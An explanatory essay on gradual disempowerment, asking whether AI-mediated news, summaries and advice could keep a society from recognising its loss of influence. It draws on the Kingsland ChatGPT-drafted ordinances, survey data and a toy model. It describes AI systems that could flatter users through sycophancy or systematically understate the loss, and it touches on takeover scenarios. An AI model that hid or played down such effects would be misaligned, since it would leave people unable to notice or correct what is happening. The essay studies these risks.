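# Could AI-mediated information stop a society from noticing its own loss of influence?

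## What is gradual disempowerment, and why does recovery depend on noticing it?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation, with no single moment of takeover. The idea comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, which has mostly dealt with sudden dangers, such as a system that escapes control or a person who uses one to build a weapon. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, because companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI when it does a job better or more cheaply than a person. Over the years, those choices could add up to a world that people no longer control.

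People might still reverse their gradual loss of influence if they noticed it. But part of what they know about their society now comes from AI-mediated information, meaning news, analysis or advice that an AI system has selected, summarised, written or interpreted. If AI both does the work and reports on how it is going, the people who would need to notice the loss could miss it.

### Why societies have served people so far

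In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe today's economies, cultures and states as "fairly aligned" with human preferences. No one fully controls these systems, yet they mostly produce outcomes that people want. The researchers credit two mechanisms. People influence the systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems have needed human labour and thought to run. A factory owner who depends on workers, for example, has to leave them fit to work, whatever the owner thinks of them. People find this implicit effect hard to recognise because they have never lived without it.

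David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, said in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Need alone cannot explain good treatment, since slave plantations needed labour too. Duvenaud's narrower claim is that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be best for growth. The thesis requires only that dependence on people has been one of the things tying institutions to human interests, and that AI could remove that dependence. It can therefore hold even if, as a historian might argue, the people who campaigned for the vote deserve more of the credit.

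The economy depends less on people when employing them costs more than it brings in. Economists usually reply that there is no fixed amount of work, and that comparative advantage (the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything) should leave people employable at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that it settles the matter, because dealing with human workers has its own costs. Firms do not want to hire twelve-year-olds, for example, even at a dollar an hour. If using a human surgeon comes to seem equally irresponsible, investors will see less reason to pay for training surgeons.

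Culture has so far spread only through people, so a song or slogan that no one cared to repeat died out. Duvenaud expects AI systems to produce culture and exchange it with one another largely without people. A norm that few people like could then spread.

Kulveit and colleagues use taxation as their example for the state. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. A general strike would barely reduce that revenue.

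These changes can reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying and publicity, which makes the next round of replacement easier. Competition adds to the pressure, because organisations that insist on keeping people involved lose ground to those that do not. None of this requires an AI system that disobeys. Every system involved could have intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what the person or organisation it serves wants, and together they could still produce an outcome that nobody wanted.

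### Losing influence while staying well off

Under relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have less influence over what happens, while under absolute disempowerment they can no longer meet even their basic needs. Most of the familiar warning signs, such as hunger, unemployment without relief or failing hospitals, appear only under absolute disempowerment.

Relative disempowerment is compatible with growth and good services. An economy in which AI does most of the work might grow very fast, and a government could use some of the proceeds to fund generous benefits and excellent clinics. Residents would live better than their grandparents did, but they could not insist that the arrangement continue, because nothing would depend on their cooperation. Income statistics would not show this lack of influence, because they record what people receive and not whether they could change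 it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same possibility, in which people stay numerous and prosperous and formal authority persists, but effective influence disappears. It scores human influence from 0 to 1 and keeps that score separate from the probability that a loss becomes permanent. This separation is useful because a society with little influence today may still have realistic ways to win it back, and while it has them its disempowerment is not permanent. The score is a simplification, because someone has to judge which forms of influence count, and a single number hides how unequally people share them.

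Duvenaud thinks that people's control over their governments is already weak, even in democracies. If so, a further decline may not differ sharply from what came before, and it would be easy to mistake for ordinary politics.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect disempowerment to be safe even when people live comfortably. Human flourishing takes substantial resources, and people who cannot command resources or influence outcomes may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive. Recovery is still feasible while disempowerment is only relative, but that is also when it has the fewest outward signs.

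### From an event to a response: the case of Kingsland

Detection here means that enough people learn of the fall in human influence, on good evidence, to act on it together. Someone must record what happens, someone must report it, others must interpret it, and enough people must come to share the conclusion and then act. If any of these steps fails, the loss can go uncorrected.

A city council could come to adopt more and more AI-drafted decisions unchanged. Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, is a partial example. On 23 December 2025 its city manager, Lee Spell, gave ChatGPT a set of data centre regulations proposed in another Georgia county and asked for a Kingsland version. The chatbot produced a draft in under a minute. The reporter Steven Hsieh, in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), traced most of the final text to ChatGPT, including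 the standards for water and noise. The council passed the regulations 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

Other measures had an even shorter path to approval. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and it passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's investigation. When Spell was preparing rules on water backflow, ChatGPT kept offering to produce another document, and he replied "yes" each time. The city approved that package almost unchanged within two weeks, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026).

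Any loss of human influence here would lie in a trend across many votes, with a council amending less each year until its vote adds nothing to the draft. Only evidence that covers years and many decisions could reveal that. It would be a stretch to call any one of these votes a loss of influence, since councils were adopting staff drafts and borrowing other places' codes long before chatbots existed, and the Kingsland members could have voted no. Spell maintains that every ordinance gets human review, but that review let through a reference to a "heavy industrial" zone that is not in the city's code and an annual fee that the water superintendent thinks should have been a one-off charge.

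Noticing AI's influence also depends on the record. Council minutes normally show a motion and a vote, and nobody had told Kingsland's members about the AI authorship before they voted. The evidence was in Spell's ChatGPT account, in 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Some officials leave no such record. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, asked why a records request had produced no chats from Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, Washington. Lund had used chatbots for city work without logging in, so there was no history to release.

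Getting records took persistence even where they existed. Hsieh filed more than 150 requests with more than 120 local governments. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when Transformer published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Spell handed over a full history. Voluntary disclosure probably would not have supplied the missing information. Washington's state guidance calls for labels on AI-generated government documents, but Sanford found no labels in the records he reviewed.

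Then someone has to decide what the facts mean, and reasonable people differ. Hsieh presents Kingsland as a real example of how AI can erode human judgement over government. In Everett, another Washington city, the council approved updates to the city's long-term plan that included large paragraphs written by ChatGPT. Mayor Cassie Franklin was not concerned, because so many people check the document. Staff had caught errors, and the published plan appears to be accurate.

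Officials can also use AI to interpret public feedback. An Everett employee asked ChatGPT to find the themes in public comments on that same plan. ChatGPT put 29 comments under a "high growth" heading and described residents as worried about the pace of development. But the employee had looked at the comments and found them generally supportive of more housing. If the employee had relied on the summary, the city would have counted supporters as opponents.

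The conclusion can spread only if people in many places see their own council's habits as part of a wider pattern. More than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, according to figures that Transformer cites, but that rate doesn't show whether anyone reviews the output. Sometimes an insider provides that information. *Should officials use AI to write laws?* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, publicly accused her colleagues of relying on AI to draft major policy, and a debate broke out on the board.

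Kingsland did eventually act, but over a different fault. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and the city had not held one for the data centre ordinance. Spell, who maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary, learned of the omission at an April meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an outside group. By early May the city was apologising for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposing a 90-day suspension, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) notes that the council later rescinded the ordinance. The local report in May covered zoning and procedure but did not mention AI, and more than six months passed before readers learned that ChatGPT had been used to draft the ordinance. An outsider could point to the missing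 hearing because she knew the law required one. Nobody had a similar reason to check how the ordinance was written, because Kingsland had no documented policy on AI use.

### Why correction needs recognition

Gradual disempowerment may have no clear date or culprit, unlike a coup, and may not force people to respond, at least until its late stages. A famine or a banking collapse, by contrast, forces some response even from people who misunderstand the cause.

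Gradual disempowerment may also remove an older safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes of the past relied on human beings, which left people some influence and caused those systems to collapse eventually if they failed to support basic needs. Starving labourers produce less and unpaid soldiers desert, even if nobody understands what went wrong. Once machines do this work, societies must rely far more on deliberate correction, which requires people to recognise the problem first.

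Visible emergencies could make gradual disempowerment harder to notice by taking up attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments rush relief to visibly collapsing sectors while human participation slowly erodes. Elections still take place, but the winners ratify algorithmic recommendations. The scenario is speculative, but in politics today, urgent problems often take priority over gradual ones.

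In Kingsland, an ordinary procedural rule gave residents back a say over data centres before the public knew anything about the chatbot, which suggests that some correction is possible without anyone grasping the wider pattern. But this repair dealt with only one ordinance, and Spell's chat history continues for months afterwards. Scattered repairs like this might slow a trend, but reversing it requires people to know that the trend exists.

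They also need to know in time. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the shorter conference version of the thesis, describes the end state as an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence. People would recover their influence through jobs that employers need done, taxes that governments need paid and votes that still change policy, but these are what erode. Early recognition matters even if the ending is abrupt. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss followed by a fast one, perhaps a coup after machines have taken over much of the military's work, and he counts a weakening grasp of what is going on among the precursors.

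### Not noticing, not minding and being unable to act

A society may notice that it is losing influence and still not respond. Franklin, the Everett mayor, sent a member of Congress a letter that ChatGPT wrote in full from a three-sentence prompt. When Sanford asked about it, she did not seem surprised and was comfortable with her staff's use of AI. The Kingsland council member who praised an unknown drafter did not know the truth, and might or might not have objected to it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, said that some people likewise find the disempowerment scenarios likely and not necessarily undesirable.

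Some people may notice their loss of influence and object, but still fail to stop it. Duvenaud compares this to a world war that everyone sees coming and brings closer by trying to prevent it, or to companies whose staff can see them growing more bureaucratic each year. Kulveit and colleagues likewise doubt that people who noticed would manage to coordinate.

The danger peculiar to AI-mediated information is that people who would object to their loss of influence, and could still do something about it, never find out. This group includes, as a borderline case, people who feel untroubled because a misleading summary gave the impression that the public still had a say. They have an opinion about the loss but no good evidence about it, so they have not noticed it. Better information does little for people who can see the problem but cannot agree on a response, and those who know the facts and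 welcome them need persuading, if anything, about values.

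## How does the argument run, and what does it assume?

Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of human influence has to explain why nothing corrects it along the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this a condition for any claim that concentrated power will end in permanent disempowerment. The argument about AI-mediated information is one attempt to meet that condition. Suppose that human influence really is falling. The argument then has four premises:

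1. People learn about their collective position largely through AI.
2. What AI conveys understates the loss.
3. Other sources are too weak to correct the understatement.
4. Unless people recognise the loss, they do not reverse it.

If all four hold, too few people recognise the loss, and it continues.

### What each premise requires

Nobody can directly observe people's collective position, meaning how much say they have, as a group, over the economy, culture and the state. A clerk who loses a job to software knows about one job, and needs someone else's figures to find out whether wages are shrinking as a share of national income. Personal experience can also mislead. Someone who types one line and gets back a finished research report may well feel more powerful, although AI supplied nearly all of the content. So people need information from beyond their own experience, and the argument's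 first premise is that most of it will come through AI, whether directly or indirectly, such as from a neighbour repeating what a chatbot wrote.

AI could understate a society's loss of influence without conveying anything false. The formal record of Kingsland's data centre ordinance shows a 3–0 vote. A chatbot that summarised that record accurately would report that elected members had made the decision, but not that another chatbot had written most of the ordinance.

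The second premise requires errors that lean towards reassurance, not just ordinary mistakes. When ChatGPT misread the public comments in Everett, it made supporters of new housing look like worried opponents. A similar mistake in another city could go the other way, and over many cities such errors would partly cancel out. There are some reasons to expect a lean towards reassurance. A system that relies on income statistics will tend to miss a loss of influence among people who live well. Sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user) could reassure people who want to believe they are still in charge. Companies and governments that gain from the change may also prefer a comforting account of it. But AI systems also learn from a lot of alarmed writing about AI, which could push their answers in the opposite direction, and an honest AI adviser might tell people that they were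 losing influence. This premise is the hardest of the four to defend by reasoning alone.

The third premise matters because a single good source with a large enough audience could undo the effect of the first two. Such a source must be independent, meaning its errors do not share a cause with those of the AI systems it is meant to check. A newspaper whose reporters start from AI summaries would not be very independent, and many outlets like it could miss the same thing at once. In Kingsland the correction came from a city manager's chat history, which few people would have taken the trouble to obtain.

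The fourth premise is too strong. A loss of influence might stop because AI became too expensive, because a war cut off the supply of chips, or because a law passed for another purpose interfered, as Georgia's hearing rule did in Kingsland. A more defensible version is that people are unlikely to reverse a broad loss on purpose unless they recognise it, and that accidental repairs will usually be too scattered to reverse it. With that change, the argument's conclusion is about what is likely rather than what must happen.

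### What Kulveit and colleagues contribute

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but their explanation is mostly about why people might fail to stop it, not why they might fail to notice. A country might try to use laws and public attitudes to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would spend their growing wealth on changing both. Voters could see every step and still be unable to prevent it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) places the passage under the heading "Coordination is Hard", which describes it well.

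They also discuss noticing elsewhere. They consider AI as a supplier of news, which is relevant to the first premise. They point out that people have never lived without the influence that comes from being needed, and so lack a reference point. They expect course correction to fail because the feedback that has kept institutions responsive to people weakens as AI displaces people. At the same time, a state might gain unprecedented influence over what its citizens think, which would make it harder for them to organise.

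These remarks support the first premise and part of the fourth. They also supply a motive for the second, since companies that shape public opinion to protect their profits have little reason to publicize what people are losing. But a motive to mislead doesn't establish that AI-mediated information, taken as a whole, understates the loss. Anyone using the full argument has to add and defend that claim, along with the claim that journalists, researchers, unions and first-hand witnesses cannot supply the missing information.

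### Who else makes a similar case

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest version of the argument, naming three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it to. It can lead to cognitive offloading, in which people hand a mental task to a tool and may lose the skill. And when people and AI systems keep learning from each other's output, the range of ideas both draw on can narrow.

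Persuasion could produce the understatement in the second premise. Offloading is relevant to the third, because a reader who has stopped comparing sources gains little from having several. Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another. This is plausible because a student who lets a chatbot weigh the evidence gets less practice at weighing it and becomes easier to persuade. The student's writing, produced with the chatbot's help, then becomes part of the text that later systems learn from.

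They think the narrowing already causes homogenisation and could later cause fragmentation, and both would block detection. In a homogenised society, nearly everyone misses the same fact, while in a fragmented one, some groups may see it clearly but the rest never hear of it or do not believe them.

Yang and colleagues have a wider concern than loss of influence. They argue that the ability to deal with any serious risk, from AI or anything else, may depend on how well institutions keep track of what is true, and they urge action before that ability erodes. Their argument has the same structure as the one about disempowerment, because in both, what is at risk is also what people would need in order to respond. They think AI could improve public knowledge more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

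In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research explicitly argue that relying on AI to sort information may gradually disempower people. They reason that AI systems may soon produce information faster than people can check it, so people will need AI to sort it for them. Opacity makes this dependence worse, because it is already hard to tell how a model weighs conflicting sources when it writes a summary, and groups of AI systems that work together may develop languages and standards of evidence that people cannot follow. In the extreme case, people would depend completely on AI experts in fields that no human still understood.

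Marchal and colleagues consider this reliance itself a form of disempowerment. In the four-premise argument, it is a cause of people failing to see their losses elsewhere. A person could rely heavily on AI for information and still learn from it that citizens no longer had much say in government.

Their account of false consensus supports the premise about other sources more directly. They imagine an AI system that picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse while preparing a report on market sentiment. It reports the story as news, and other systems repeat it. A careful reader who checked several outlets would find that they agreed and might take this as confirmation. But the same researchers describe how AI could serve as a "backstop" against deception by flagging errors in political debate as they happen, so they do not treat the bad outcome as certain.

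In an earlier position paper, *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. They trace hidden influence to how companies develop AI, and argue that society can amplify it into something dangerous. They believe early intervention could still reverse the damage.

Misperception can also affect the people who govern. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) discusses the feedback between the public and its institutions, including the risk that AI will make institutions worse at registering what the public wants. The Everett summary is a small example. A government that misreads its citizens in this way might believe it was still following their wishes and see no reason to warn them that they were losing influence.

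People may miss some gradual losses of influence whoever supplies their news. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already ceded authority. This supports the idea that a society could overlook its own loss of influence, but if people would miss a slow loss anyway, AI-mediated information may add little to the danger. The argument therefore depends on whether people would notice less with AI-mediated information than without it, and nobody should assume that they would notice well without it.

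The researchers who agree here are largely developing a shared idea, so their papers should not count as separate confirmations of it. Zhonghao He and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are authors of both *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* and *AI Epistemic Risks*. Marchal and colleagues, the paper on democratic systems, and the paper on arms control all cite Kulveit and colleagues.

### When distortion grows with the loss

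In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) explain why people don't always stop a threat once it gets bad enough. The threat wears down their capacity to respond by weakening their ability to understand the problem, coordinate, or carry out a plan. Their example is a criminal organisation taking over a city. It intimidates witnesses, corrupts the police and builds a reputation that silences its opponents, and each success makes the next one easier.

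Kulveit and colleagues' answer about noticing is mainly about coordination, while the argument about AI-mediated information concerns damage to understanding. The four premises don't include the claim that this damage gets worse as the loss of influence grows. AI might understate the loss by the same modest amount throughout, and a small model shows how much the argument depends on whether the understatement grows.

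The model is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to any real society. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Let m be the share of their information that comes through AI. Other sources report the loss accurately, as L. AI understates it by a fraction equal to L, so it hides a tenth of the loss when people have lost a tenth of their influence, and half of the loss when they have lost half. What AI conveys is therefore L(1 − L). If people give each kind of information a weight equal to its share, the loss they perceive is

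(1 − m)L + mL(1 − L) = L(1 − mL).

Suppose that they react once perceived loss reaches 0.35.

| Share of information through AI (m) | AI understates the loss by | Actual loss when people react |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no AI) | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | a fraction equal to L | about 0.42 |
| 0.6 | a fraction equal to L | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | a fraction equal to L | about 0.61 |
| 0.8 | a fraction equal to L | never |
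| 0.8 | a fixed 20% | about 0.42 |

When 80% of information comes through AI, perceived loss peaks at 0.3125, when people have actually lost 0.625 of their influence. It then falls to 0.2 by the time they have lost all of it. After the peak, people would think their position was improving while it kept getting worse.

With the same 80% share and a fixed understatement of 20%, perceived loss is 0.84L. It keeps rising with the real loss and reaches 0.35 when L is about 0.42, so people still react, but late. A fixed understatement could prevent any reaction only if AI hid more than about 81% of the loss, so a moderate one only delays recognition. An understatement that grows with the loss can prevent recognition.

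Detection changes abruptly from late to never when m passes about 0.71. A society could therefore add AI to its news and advice for years, with detection only getting later, and then lose the ability to detect its loss of influence at all. Just below that point, people have only a brief opportunity to respond. At m = 0.7, perceived loss stays above 0.35 only while actual loss is between about 0.61 and 0.82. If people spent that period arguing about what to do, the problem would then seem to go away.

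The "never" result in the table depends heavily on the numbers. If people reacted at a perceived loss of 0.30 instead of 0.35, they would react even with m = 0.8, once they had lost half of their influence.

The argument also depends on whether distortion grows as people lose influence. It might, because the organisations that gain influence would have more money and power to shape information. Fewer people would also work inside companies and governments, leaving fewer witnesses for anyone, human or AI, to draw on. But a larger loss may be harder to hide. A council adopting one AI draft unchanged would be unremarkable, but after ten years of unchanged drafts, a student could find the pattern in the archives. In that case distortion would shrink as the loss grew, and the model's worst result would disappear.

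### What the model leaves out

The model gives everyone the same mix of information, so its most important omission is a small group that sees the loss directly and convinces others. A civil servant who watches ministers sign whatever the software recommends sees the loss firsthand, not through a chatbot. That person's m is close to 0 for that part of government, and they would react at a loss of 0.35 even in a society where the average person never would.

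Such a group might not have to convince people of very much. In the society with m = 0.8, if the group's testimony replaced AI as the source of nine percentage points of everyone else's information, m would fall to 0.71 and people would react when the loss reached about 0.65. If it replaced 20 percentage points, they would react at 0.50. But testimony can itself pass through AI. A citizen who reads the civil servant's warning in an AI summary, or asks a chatbot whether to believe it, is still relying on AI-mediated information. So it matters a great deal whether witnesses can reach the public directly and whether the public trusts them.

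The model also has no point of no return. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that such a point typically comes well before the worst of the damage and that people usually cannot tell where it is. If it were at a loss of 0.50, every society with m above 0.6 would react too late, including those the table shows as reacting.

People might also learn that AI understates the loss and correct for it, but this would only partly help. At m = 0.8, a perceived loss of 0.30 fits an actual loss of either 0.50 or 0.75, so even citizens who knew the exact formula would need other evidence to tell which was true.

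### The objection that people push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the related gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh are too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In Jedlička's reading, the feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make the risk worse, and the public looks on while things decline, although people have often fought back against disruptive technology.

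That reading is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider people using laws and culture to protect human work but argue that this resistance would probably fail. Jedlička is right, though, that they spend little time on organised conflict, and the mechanisms in the critique are a good test of the four premises.

One is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening, whatever the facts. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Customers can also stay calm about a bank that is unsound. Jedlička expects that changing interpretations of AI could shift public attitudes sharply, and notes that experts and the public already disagree widely about it. This counts against assuming that everyone will receive one reassuring story. But it also makes the first two premises matter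 more, because if interpretation decides how people respond, whoever supplies the interpretation has great influence over the response.

Another is mobilisation, in which shared beliefs turn into organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt its training data, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 for rules on its use. These people did not need a news service to know what was happening to their trades, which is strong evidence that other sources can be good enough when a loss is personal and material.

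The older cases are weaker evidence about relative disempowerment, because someone who receives generous benefits but whose vote no longer changes policy has nothing as obvious as a power loom to object to. Noticing a threat also does not guarantee successful resistance, since the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

Mobilisation is a stronger objection to the premise that people cannot reverse a loss without recognising it. Jedlička observes that when companies lay off staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the real cause. People angry about layoffs could win limits on AI that happened to preserve human influence, even if none of them had thought about disempowerment. They could also pursue the wrong goal, for example by securing generous payments for displaced workers while leaving decisions to machines. Such protest could therefore reverse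 a loss that people had not recognised, but it could not be relied on to do so.

The critique also draws on reactance theory from social psychology, which holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom become motivated to restore it. An AI system that gave orders or watched people closely might well provoke this reaction, but a helpful and flattering one might not. Jedlička accepts that some people will grow attached to AI and defend it. The theory predicts resistance only from people who feel their freedom is threatened, and a reassuring account of society would make people less likely to feel this.

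The toy model's weakest assumption is that everyone reacts at the same level of perceived loss. In the threshold models that Jedlička cites, people join in once enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard example in 1978. In a crowd of a hundred, one person will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, another if two have, and so on, so all hundred riot. If the person who needed one predecessor needs two instead, only the first person riots. Two societies with almost identical opinions can therefore behave very differently, which is one reason revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them.

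Even if the average person perceives too little loss of influence to react, widespread unrest could still break out if a few people acted and others followed. AI-mediated information would affect this process too, because people can follow only those whose actions they hear about. A summary that played down a protest as a minor disturbance might be enough to keep others from joining.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest begins "out of the blue", and that a government might suppress the unrest and come out stronger. Late unrest is much less useful to the argument about detection than early unrest, because strikes lose their force once machines do most of the work.

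Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, since their laws and institutions differ. Jedlička uses this to argue against a uniform worldwide decline. It may be the most useful part of the critique for anyone who doubts that other sources are too weak. A country that kept people in its courts, newsrooms and ministries would give its neighbours the reference point that Kulveit and colleagues think is missing. Its reporters could describe what had changed next door, as an outsider from a river-protection group did when she pointed out Kingsland's missing hearing. The neighbours would benefit less if they learned about that country through the same AI systems that described their own country to them.

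## How much news, analysis and advice reaches people through AI?

In the toy model, people never recognised their loss of influence once AI carried more than about 71% of their information. Nobody has measured that share for a real society. Surveys count how many people use AI and how often, but not how much of their information comes from it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news on Mondays and watches television every evening still counts as a weekly user. The surveys do show that AI is not currently close to being most people's main source of news.

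### Chatbots are still a minor source of news

The widest international figures come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre. In its survey, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through online platforms.

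In the United States, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center polling reported by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in *Опрос* (2026). Only 3% did so often, and 65% never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots to find out about the midterm elections, although about half of adults use them for something. An election is one of the few occasions when many people look into who governs them, so the low figure counts against the view that the first premise already holds.

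The premise looks more plausible as a forecast. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by the report's lead author, compares the results with earlier years for the six countries surveyed since 2024: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025).

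| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The share of people who get news from AI every week (bottom row) will reach half in about 14 years if it keeps growing by three percentage points a year. If it instead keeps growing by half each year, as it did from 2025 to 2026, it will take a little over four years. Three data points are too few to tell which projection is right.

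The middle row may matter more than the bottom one. People who research a topic with a chatbot can learn a lot about their society without thinking of it as news. So can people who ask AI for advice, which 20% of respondents had done in the past week. For example, someone who asks whether it is worth joining a union or going to a council meeting gets a view of how much influence ordinary people have, even if the answer mentions no recent events.

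People also use chatbots to work out what the news means. The Reuters Institute found that people who use chatbots for news most often asked follow-up questions (42%), followed by getting the latest stories (35%) and asking for a summary (34%). A third asked the chatbot to judge how reliable a source was. AI may therefore supply a larger share of people's interpretations than of their facts, and recognising a slow loss of influence depends heavily on interpretation.

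Weekly use was 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those with little interest. Keen followers of the news have other sources to compare with a chatbot's answer, but friends and relatives are also likely to ask them about politics, so an error they miss could spread further than the usage figures suggest.

Only 20% of the Digital News Report's respondents trusted news from chatbots, but trust was much higher among chatbot users (44%) than among everyone else (17%). Simon found that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers they got. Yet when he and his colleagues asked why people used AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and only 21% chose more reliable information. A warning that AI is unreliable might not change the habits of people who use it because it is quick.

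### Search summaries reach far more people

Many people who never open a chatbot still read AI-written answers, because search engines now place them above the links. Across the nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or used such an answer in the past week. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, Google's version. News organisations also publish bullet-point AI summaries of stories, and 20% of the nine-country sample had seen one.

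These figures overstate how much news reaches people this way, because most searches have nothing to do with public affairs. Google also shows links to original reporting instead of AI Overviews for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories. But it does show AI Overviews for background questions related to the news. Someone who searched for a council's vote on the day would probably see links to local reporting, while someone who asked how much say residents have over data centres would be more likely to get an AI answer. A gradual loss of influence is rarely breaking news, so this restriction does little to direct people to original reporting about it.

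A summary matters less if readers also open the article behind it. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) analysed Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, against 15% when none did. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of questions people searched for, since a question that a summary can answer may need no further reading.

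The available evidence on chatbots relies on people's memory of what they did. In 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. The share ranged from 1% in the UK to 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so about four in ten of those users said they clicked through regularly. The low overall share therefore doesn't show that chatbot users ignore sources. Those who clicked through were also more likely than search or social media users to be checking the story or finding out about its source.

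### AI earlier in the chain

People who avoid chatbots and search summaries may still read articles that AI helped to write. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote about 9% of US news articles, wholly or in part, a figure that Marchal and colleagues cite. The estimate comes from running detection software on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers. AI text was more common in smaller local papers. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

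The estimate dates from the summer of 2025 and relies on a detector that can make mistakes. It also counts articles that AI polished the same as articles that AI wrote from scratch. The local pattern still matters because a small paper may be the only outlet that covers a council like Kingsland's. Readers also can't say accurately how much AI-written news they see, because few of these articles disclose that AI was used. In Simon's survey, 24% of people remembered seeing an AI label in the past week, but that figure can't account for unlabeled articles.

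Journalists use AI much more widely than the 9% suggests. In a 2026 survey by Muck Rack, a public relations software company, 82% of journalists said they used some form of it in their work. That total includes both transcribing interviews and asking a chatbot which documents matter, though only the second affects what a reporter looks for. Figures for public servants are just as ambiguous, because one official might use AI to fix a spreadsheet formula and another, as in Everett, to tell the city what residents think.

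AI can also summarise the same information several times before it reaches a reader. An official might use it to summarise public comments, a reporter might use it to condense the official's report, and a resident might read a search engine's AI summary of the reporter's article. Each might check their summary against its source and find it accurate, but a detail lost in the first summary would be missing from all the later ones. Legislators can also be the final readers, as Kingsland's council was.

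### Agents that bring information unasked

So far, most people have had to ask a question or run a search to get information from AI. Personal agents could change that. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web unprompted, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan that month. Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

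When Simon and his colleagues surveyed people in the nine countries, 67% of respondents had not used an agent in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had only experimented. Buying a train ticket would count as a real task, so the share who relied on an agent for news must have been below 14%.

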